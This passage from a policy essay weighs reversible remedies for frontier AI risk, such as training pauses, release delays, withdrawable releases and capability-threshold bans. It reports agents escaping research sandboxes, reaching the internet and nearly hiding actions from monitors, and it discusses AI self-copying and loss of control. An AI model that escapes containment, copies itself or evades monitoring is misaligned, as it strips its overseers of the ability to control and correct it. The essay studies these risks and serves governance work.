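A fix must also reach the people who need it. In February 2026, developers of Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, fixed a flaw in its source code without knowing that attackers could exploit it, and didn't release a new version at the time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they released updated versions only after OpenAI found the flaw while testing its own defenses and disclosed it. By then the fix had existed for more than six months, but people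 using the released version didn't have it.

### Pauses and restarts in 2026

A pause in training is the easiest remedy to reverse. The developer loses time and money, but it keeps its latest checkpoint and can resume from there.

OpenAI ended its two-week summer pause and restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, but it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. The company said it had "incurred great cost" in strengthening its safeguards, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), but it gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

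The August safeguards did not prevent another escape. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes this as the company's second pause in three months.

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began in September, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company didn't disclose the restart until 23 October, so for 22 days a rival or regulator relying on its public statements would have thought training was still on hold.

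OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents attack its research environments. The agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses before restarting, and that it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

There is less confirmation from outside OpenAI. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that they hadn't verified the fixes. OpenAI expects to need more pauses as new problems appear, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*.

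Anthropic stopped at an earlier point. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he will extend the delay if safety work is not far enough along by then. No model exists yet, so there would be nothing to delete or steal.

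Such a delay is hard for outsiders to check, however. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical commentary by Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Its writer still believes the company postponed something, because its stock market prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk.

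Anthropic also now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. The wait helps keep mistakes reversible, because once a flawed model has written code or prepared training data for its successor, withdrawing it no longer removes its influence. Amodei recommends a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*.

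The summer's detection lags roughly indicate how long such a wait should be. AISI's three days and OpenAI's nine days in the Hugging Face case would both fit within a 14-day wait. OpenAI's 54 days in the Medicare case would fit within 90 days but not 14. Anthropic's earliest case took at least 85 days to detect, so even 90 days might have been too short. Better monitoring would shorten these lags and reduce the need for a longer wait.

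### How long before an open model catches up?

Withdrawing one company's model stops being an effective remedy once anyone can download another with the same ability. Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026) suggests that this might happen about four months after the closed model's release, and AISI's finding about GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks points to a similar interval. If a tester found a banned ability in a closed model on the day of its release, a regulator might have about that long to act before the same ability appeared in an open model, which cannot be recalled once people have downloaded it.

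Four months is a rough guide at best. If testers take three months to find the ability, only one month is left for a response, while a developer that tests a model well before release gains time. An open model may match a closed one in mathematics but trail it in hacking, so the general lag may not apply to the banned ability. The gap could widen if developers of open models stopped publishing their best work, or shrink if they learned to train more efficiently. Amodei's statement that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models is about the gap between countries, not the gap between open and closed models.

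The estimate also applies only to abilities. If testers discover that a closed model breaks into computers unprompted, they can't conclude that an equally capable open model will do the same four months later, because its developer will have trained it differently. The open model might behave better or worse, and someone would have to test it to find out.

Defenders may need longer than the interval. The Brotli fix took more than four months to reach users, even though it was already written.

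### Release now, wait, or keep the power to withdraw

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value." Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to build on a natural area when the loss would be permanent. They showed that if people may later learn more about the area's value, waiting can be the better choice even for someone indifferent to risk. Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, found that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages choose the irreversible option too readily.

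The same reasoning applies to releasing a model. Suppose a release earns 10 in each of two periods. It also has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 150 in the second period, and the developer learns after the first period whether it will.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no way back | 10 + 10 − 0.1 × 150 | 5 |
| Wait one period, then release only if safe | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
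| Release now, and withdraw if unsafe | 10 + 0.9 × 10 | 19 |

A developer choosing only between an irrevocable release and never releasing would release, since 5 is better than nothing. Waiting is better than either, because it gives up 11 in earnings on average but avoids an expected loss of 15. A release that the developer can withdraw is best, because it collects the first period's earnings and avoids the loss.

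Most of that advantage depends on detection. If the developer has probability d of discovering a real danger in time, a release it can withdraw is worth 5 + 14d. This is 19 with perfect detection and 12 with even odds. With no detection it falls to 5, the same as publishing the weights, because the developer never learns that it should withdraw the release.

Imperfect detection also makes waiting less valuable. If the test catches the danger with probability d, waiting and then releasing whatever passes is worth 14d − 5. That is better than an immediate irrevocable release only if d is above about 71%.

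The example also assumes that the developer learns of the danger whether or not it has released the model. This is often reasonable for a banned ability, because testers can check for it in the laboratory. But a banned use may be discovered only once customers have the model. In that case, a developer that waits learns nothing, and a release in the second period would be worth 10 − 15, or −5. It would do better never to release the model, which is worth 0, or to release it to a small group whose access it can withdraw. OpenAI did something like the latter with Astra's advanced cyber functions.

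A developer may also keep the earnings while other people suffer the whole loss. It would then value an irrevocable release at 20, more than either alternative, and would have no financial reason to wait or to keep the power to withdraw.

### What waiting costs

A developer cannot recover the 10 it gives up in the first period. If the chance of danger in the example were below about 7% instead of 10%, waiting would lose more than it saved, even with perfect detection.

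Sunstein (2006) develops this objection in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*. He accepts that people should sometimes pay to avoid an irreversible harm, but observes that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. Precautions also have permanent costs. A country that spends money on cutting emissions, for instance, cannot get it back if the danger turns out to be smaller than it feared. A rule against every irreversible step would therefore forbid some precautions too.

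For AI, the lost benefits could include lives. If a model would have helped doctors find a treatment a year sooner, the deaths of patients in that year are as irreversible as deaths caused by a premature release. A regulator who counts only the victims of premature release will delay too much. Those victims are harder to estimate, though, because the worst harms may have no precedent, while a developer can usually describe the good it hopes a model will do.

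A developer that delays a release can also lose its lead. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He called the new six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Society does not necessarily lose when the company does, since customers may get similar benefits from a competitor. But the delay could increase the danger if that competitor takes fewer precautions.

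This is a reason for developers to slow down together. Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Amodei still rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", citing AI's benefits and the risk that authoritarian states would build it first. But he wants to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a block would forgo fewer benefits than a general pause because it would end for each developer once its safeguards were good enough.

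### Lifting a ban

Delay does more harm if governments can't end a ban that has served its purpose. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed major arms control and environmental treaties, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement. None listed conditions that, once met, would end the whole treaty. They mainly set out how a dissatisfied member could leave.

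A limit on AI training would need something better, because its members would expect large benefits from relaxing it. Finke considers several ways to decide when to do so:

- With a fixed expiry date, everyone knows when the limit ends, but the danger may not have passed by then. Developers who expect no renewal could also spend the last months preparing for a rush.
- A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might disagree with its judgment or resent giving up the decision.
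- If any member can withdraw because of extraordinary events, governments may be more willing to join, but they may later dispute whether a withdrawal was legitimate, as happened when North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Finke recommends a fixed period for a new organization to work out the conditions for safe development, and would allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances. Whatever the conditions, companies that want to train larger models would try to meet them on paper. Other groups might try to keep the limit after it had become unnecessary.

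One answer is to make rules easier to revise. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warns that premature rules could be badly designed and obstruct progress, while slow ones could leave high risks in place. He favors rough early commitments that companies test and keep revising, as they do with their products. But easy revision also lets a company weaken its own rules, as Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment shows. A government could reduce this problem by requiring an outside body to approve any relaxation, though this would also slow corrections.

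How quickly the benefits return also depends on what the ban covers. A company can offer a service as soon as a use ban ends, because the model already exists, but after a capability ban developers may first have to train one. If the ban also held back data center construction, they would wait longer. According to Finke, the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, and the fastest planned schedule for a one-gigawatt data center is 12 months.

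## Which bans suit harms that can happen only once?

A one-shot harm is so large or final that nobody could punish, correct or learn from it afterward, whereas a developer can delete a faulty model and a government can lift a mistaken ban. A ban meant to prevent such a harm is useful only if people detect a breach while they can still stop the harm. Capability bans meet this condition best, especially if they take effect below the dangerous level. But they also block the most lawful work, so it matters which harms really can happen only once.

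### The case against relying on punishment

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. He classed a recession as endurable and a genocide as terminal. He defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically. He concluded that people can't manage such risks by waiting to see what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it.

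Applied to bans, this reasoning gives three objections to ex post enforcement:

- Nobody may be left to impose a penalty or to suffer one.
- The loss would exceed any penalty that a court could collect.
- Lawmakers could not use the first failure to improve the rules.

A penalty has to follow a breach of the law, but the breach can come before the harm. If a law forbids using AI to prepare a biological attack, the police can arrest people who do so before they release anything. Extinction would leave no judges or defendants, but the first objection applies fully only when the breach and the harm are the same event, or when too little time separates them.

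Anyone who would die in the disaster also has a reason to avoid it, whatever the law says. That reason won't restrain a person who wants to die or wrongly thinks the danger is slight, and it may not make other people careful enough. Suppose a chief executive sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that a new system will kill everyone. He might accept that risk to his own life for a great fortune, but for the world the risk amounts to about eight million deaths on average.

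The second objection extends the problem of firms that can't pay for the harm they cause. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) asks whether leading AI companies could pay about $20 billion in damages, all or most of which insurers could feasibly cover. That amount would cover only 2% of the losses from a $1 trillion pandemic.

A charge collected in advance avoids part of this difficulty. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that governments act as insurers of last resort and collect contributions from developers. Governments normally have a financial reason to do this, because they would otherwise have to pay for the disaster themselves. The paper concedes that this reason disappears for existential risks, since no government could pay for them. The charge could still discourage dangerous projects, but officials would have to set it without past claims to guide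 them.

Other ways of learning are more useful than the third objection implies. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They couldn't settle the question by trial and error, so they relied on calculation. AI developers are in a weaker position because they have no comparable theory for calculating what a large model will do.

An essay published by IEET, an institute that studies emerging technologies, rejects the premise that some harms can happen only once. Its author believes that humans are not powerful enough to build a weapon that could kill everyone, and that they are resilient enough to recover from the errors of ordinary science. Humanity's past recoveries support this view less than they seem to, because if humanity had died out, no one would be here to observe it.

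### Which harms leave no second chance?

| | Extinction | Permanent loss of control to AI | Very large disaster with survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone punish those responsible? | No | Humans may survive but lack the power | Yes, if they are alive and identifiable |
| Can anyone repair the damage? | No | No | In part |
| Can anyone use the lesson? | No | No | Yes |

Most of the AI disasters people discuss probably belong in the last column. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think humanity could probably survive AI-assisted wars, cyberattacks and biological weapons. They consider AI systems that could permanently disempower humanity a greater and less reversible danger. Their concession about the other disasters is notable because they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute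 (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to such systems.

Loss of control can be reversible at first. An agent that copies itself to an outside server breaches a ban on self-copying, but staff may still find the copy and shut it down. Control is permanently lost only when nobody can do that. A behavior ban can therefore help even with harms that can happen only once, if the early acts are visible and the system can't yet resist.

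*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that existential risk research has neglected a large body of work on genocide because the field's terms are too narrow. Bostrom's scheme partly supports this criticism, since it treats genocide as terminal for the people who suffer it. A people destroyed this way gets no second chance, though the rest of the world can still hold trials and change its laws.

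The size of a harm therefore doesn't determine on its own which kind of ban suits it. A more practical test is whether a society could still enforce and revise its rules afterwards. It could do so after a pandemic that killed millions, although the deaths would be permanent. Advance checks might still be worthwhile, but regulators could weigh them against penalties, compensation and better preparation for the next outbreak.

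### Deterring a breach and preventing one

Deterring most attempts to break a ban may be enough if a society can survive a breach. For a harm that can happen only once, how often attempts succeed also matters.

Gan's model of an AI pause shows the difference. At the start of the pause, 0.032 findings a month would deter the follower, but a follower that broke out anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. To keep successful breakouts to a share β of attempts, the monitoring rate m has to satisfy

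m ≥ ln(1/β)/w

where w is the response window. With a 12-month window and a limit of 5%, m is ln(20)/12, or 0.25 findings a month.

| Monitoring standard | Findings per month | Breakouts caught within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to deter | 0.032 | 32% |
| The most both countries would pay for | 0.056 | 49% |
| At most 1 attempt in 20 succeeds | 0.250 | 95% |
| At most 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds | 0.576 | 99.9% |

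Prevention at the 5% standard takes about eight times as much monitoring as deterrence, and 4.5 times as much as the two countries would pay for. They would agree to it only if monitoring cost less than a quarter as much, or if the window were about 54 months.

These figures are calculated from illustrative inputs. The length of the window doesn't affect the eightfold ratio, but different payoffs would.

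Deterrence still reduces the total risk, because it makes attempts rarer. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a government tries a breakout despite the threat. At the deterrence level, the chance of a successful breakout is 3.4% a year, or about 29% over ten years. At the prevention standard, it is 0.25% a year, or about 2.5% over ten years. The higher figure is too high for a treaty meant to prevent human extinction, though it could be acceptable for one on fishing quotas.

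More findings also give governments more occasions to act on incomplete evidence. Bostrom would allow a state or coalition to use force, as a last resort, against a country that refused to control a technology likely to destroy humanity. He argues that they can't wait for a visible demonstration of the danger, because the demonstration itself might destroy humanity. But governments can misjudge hidden programs or exaggerate them for their own purposes. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons stockpiles that nobody later found. A mistaken attack over AI could start the kind of war that the ban was meant to prevent.

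### Disasters that take time

Many catastrophes build up over days or months, and people can cut them short. A pandemic begins with a few infections. If the number doubles every five days, health officials who start to respond 30 days earlier face one sixty-fourth as many infections. Early detection can also help against some terminal dangers. Bostrom thinks people would have a good chance of diverting an asteroid if they saw it in time.

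A use ban with fast detection may be enough when damage grows slowly and someone knows how to stop it, so there is good reason not to treat every large harm as one that can happen only once.

A slow disaster leaves time for a response only if people can see its early stages. Bostrom also describes a pathogen that combines high mortality with a long period before symptoms appear. If it spread unnoticed for 30 days at the rate above, infections would have multiplied by 64 by the time doctors saw the first patient. An AI system trying to escape human control might likewise hide its progress until people could no longer stop it.

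### What a warning has to do

Smaller incidents may come before a disaster and reveal its cause. Suppose a weakness produces, on average, ten minor incidents for every catastrophe, all occurring independently at random. The chance that at least one minor incident comes before the first catastrophe is 10/11, or 91%. If people recognize and report only one in ten minor incidents, the chance of a usable warning falls to 50%.

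Someone then has to fix the weakness in time. If the catastrophe happens once in ten years on average and the repair takes six months, the chance that it will happen during the repair is about 5%.

The calculation also assumes that small and large failures share a cause. The Hugging Face attack may be a fair warning of worse escapes, but it provides much less information about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. A developer that blocked every route its agents used in July would learn almost nothing about that biological risk from doing so.

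Biological attacks have produced warnings, but people can miss them. In 1993, members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo. The strain was harmless, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. Neighbors complained about the smell, but scientists identified the bacteria only years later, after the cult's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway.

Other industries track near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but didn't. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites aviation rules that require near misses to be investigated without assigning blame, and banking rules that treat them as data for managing risk. AI regulations and incident databases, by contrast, differ on whether a near miss counts as an incident.

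*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends easy reporting channels, protection for staff who raise concerns, and fixed routines for turning reports into new tests and rules. The routines matter as much as the reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that collecting incidents doesn't reduce risk by itself, and that investigators must also find the technical and organizational causes. The signals OpenAI missed before July support this.

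The work of reporting may be manageable. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that a company has to do this work only when something goes wrong, and that regulators can ask for less documentation on milder events. Near misses are more common than accidents, though, so a short form would matter more for them.

Liability can discourage reporting. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes requiring developers of the most advanced models to carry insurance and making them strictly liable, up to a limit, for harm from events that caused or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. Like very large punitive damages, these rules would give developers a reason to hide near misses, an incentive that aviation's no-blame rule is meant to avoid. A legislature could keep voluntary reports out of court and punish concealment instead. Developers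 would then have less to fear from reporting, and victims could still sue using other evidence.

### Protection against breaches nobody foresaw

Lawmakers can write a ban only for a danger they have thought of. Vaccines, protective equipment and disease surveillance help whether an outbreak comes from a criminal, a laboratory accident or nature. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that these measures make pervasive state surveillance unnecessary even if many people could cause a pandemic.

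Bostrom also favors part of this approach. He wants governments to speed up work on vaccines, drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons, and to stockpile treatments and rehearse quarantines. In his terms, enough resilience could turn a terminal risk into an endurable one. Penalties and learning after the harm would then be useful again.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are pessimistic because they think some technologies, including biological weapons, are much easier to attack with than to defend against. Bostrom gives an example that supports this view. In an Australian experiment, a modified mousepox virus killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones.

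Even partial protection is valuable when combined with a ban. If a ban stops nine attacks in ten and preparation contains four in five, only one attack in 50 causes a pandemic, provided the two measures fail independently. They may not, because an attacker skilled enough to get around the ban might also choose a disease that existing vaccines don't cover.

Resilience helps less against a permanent loss of control. A population can recover from a disease when treatments arrive, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues believe that humanity couldn't recover from a failure to control a sufficiently advanced AI. Protection against that danger would have to rely more on a ban.

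### Four bans on AI help with a pandemic pathogen

Lawmakers could write a ban on AI help in making a pandemic pathogen in four ways:

- **Use:** nobody may use AI to make such a pathogen.
- **Assistance:** no AI system may give anyone substantial help in making one.
- **Ability:** no AI system may be able to give such help.
- **Ability with a margin:** no AI system may pass a threshold set some way below that ability.

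| Ban | When a breach shows | What it can miss | Lawful work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | During preparation, if a provider or the police notice, otherwise when people fall ill | Users who hide their purpose or run a model privately | Very little, apart from the privacy lost to monitoring |
| Assistance | At the first forbidden answer, if anyone recognizes it | Rare jailbreaks, and harmless-looking answers that someone combines | Some vaccine and disease research that needs similar answers |
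| Ability | At the first good test after the model gains the ability | Secret models, poor tests, and skills gained after testing | Research that depends on the most advanced biological skills |
| Ability with a margin | At a test before the model becomes dangerous | The same, and sudden jumps past the whole margin | The same, and useful work between the two levels |

A use ban should exist because it has few drawbacks and lets police arrest people who are still preparing an attack. By itself, it is a weak defense against a harm that can happen only once, since the most determined attackers may not fear prison and can run a downloaded model where no provider can monitor them.

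The assistance ban is a behavior ban, so testers can look for violations before release but can't rule out rare ones. If a model's refusal fails once in 1,000 attempts, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one forbidden answer. A provider may block the attacker's account before then, but nobody can block an attacker who runs a private copy of the model. This ban would protect people well against casual misuse but poorly against a patient attacker who has the model's weights.

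When a single success could cause the harm, the main advantage of a capability ban is that repeated requests won't get a model to do something it lacks the ability to do. But if the ban's threshold is set at the dangerous level, the model is already dangerous, and perhaps already stolen, by the time a tester finds the breach.

If a capability ban sets its limit below the dangerous level, the developer would ideally discover a breach while the model was still too weak to give dangerous help. It could then stop training and delete the model. A theft before the breach was discovered would also be less serious, though how much less would depend on how hard it was for the thief to train the stolen copy to the dangerous level.

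The margin deprives researchers of model skills that are useful and not yet dangerous. A government could reduce this loss by licensing a few secure laboratories to keep models with those skills, but each laboratory would be another place from which someone could steal a model. It could also apply the margin only to the narrow skills most specific to making a pandemic pathogen. For ordinary biology, a use ban and restrictions on assistance would disrupt far less research than a capability ban.

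People who consider a pandemic survivable may prefer a ban on AI assistance, combined with better disease surveillance, to a capability ban. The case for a capability ban's extra safety margin is strongest for pathogens that could spread unnoticed and that defenders couldn't treat. For lesser dangers, the certain loss of useful research may outweigh a small reduction in risk.

### How large should the margin be?

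To set the margin, a regulator first has to decide what level of ability is dangerous. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that, by releasing a system, accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor will acquire a biological weapon. If that were the limit and 20 groups were trying, the system could raise each group's chance of success by only about 0.0005%. No test can measure such a small change directly, so the regulator would have to rely partly on expert judgment.

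The margin then depends on how fast capabilities grow, how often testers check them, and how long a response takes. In the worst case, a model passes the lower threshold just after a test. Nobody notices until the next test, and the model keeps improving while people confirm the result and halt its development.

Let D be the dangerous level, T the time between tests, R the response time and d the time in which capability doubles. The lower threshold L must then satisfy

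L ≤ D / 2^((T + R)/d)

The table shows the highest safe threshold as a percentage of the dangerous level. The first two growth rates are AISI's estimates for cyber capabilities from November 2025 and February 2026, and the last is twice as fast as the second. Biological capabilities may grow at a different rate and have no agreed scale on which a doubling has a clear meaning, so the numbers only illustrate the method.

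| Tests and response | Doubling in 8 months | Doubling in 4.7 months | Doubling in 2.35 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly tests, one month to respond | 84% | 74% | 55% |
| Tests every three months, one month to respond | 71% | 55% | 31% |
| Tests every six months, three months to respond | 46% | 27% | 7% |

A company that acts on an early doubt can realistically respond within a month, since OpenAI took 26 days from its first doubt about Astra to the Critical designation. A government that had to hold hearings would need more time and therefore a lower threshold.

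Testing more often reduces the lawful work that a ban blocks. So does stopping development automatically at each test until the results are in, because the model can't improve in the meantime. With monthly tests and a doubling time of 4.7 months, an automatic stop would raise the safe threshold from 74% to 86% of the dangerous level. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that although new capabilities may arrive faster than people can respond to them, this doesn't prove that safeguards are inadequate, because a developer can hold back a release until further controls are ready.

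The margin must also cover errors in the test. If testers might measure only 80% of a model's real ability, the 74% threshold must drop to about 60%. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends testing both at the critical level and within a margin of it, and setting the thresholds before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a developer with a valuable model could argue for a narrower margin after the model had crossed the threshold.

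Sudden jumps in capability are harder to allow for. Google DeepMind's safety framework mentions a "safety buffer" and provides for more frequent tests if progress makes it inadequate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the company's testing schedule at only 10%, partly because the framework doesn't define the buffer. The review also objects that the schedule depends on noticing a jump. By then, the model's capabilities could already exceed what the safeguards can handle, so frequent tests at fixed intervals would be safer.

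A regulator could still watch for faster growth in capability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) measures a company's rate of progress as the gain in capability from one model to another, divided by the time between them. It proposes an alarm that sounds when this rate reaches five times a baseline over at least three months. In those three months, a company could make as much progress as it normally makes in 15 months. The alarm would help set the next margin, but the current margin would already have to be large enough to cover the jump that triggered the alarm.

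When nobody knows where the dangerous level lies, regulators can set a cautious limit on something they can measure. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose banning any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. They chose a low limit because they think one set too high could be disastrous. Their limit would already prohibit training a model like DeepSeek's R1, which used about four times that many operations. It would need to fall as training methods improve.

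A regulator may also be able to raise a capability threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects thresholds to change as society adapts to more capable AI. If health agencies could detect a new disease within days and produce a vaccine within weeks, a model would have to be more capable before its help could lead to a catastrophe. A threshold set the same distance below that dangerous level would then leave more of biology open to lawful use.
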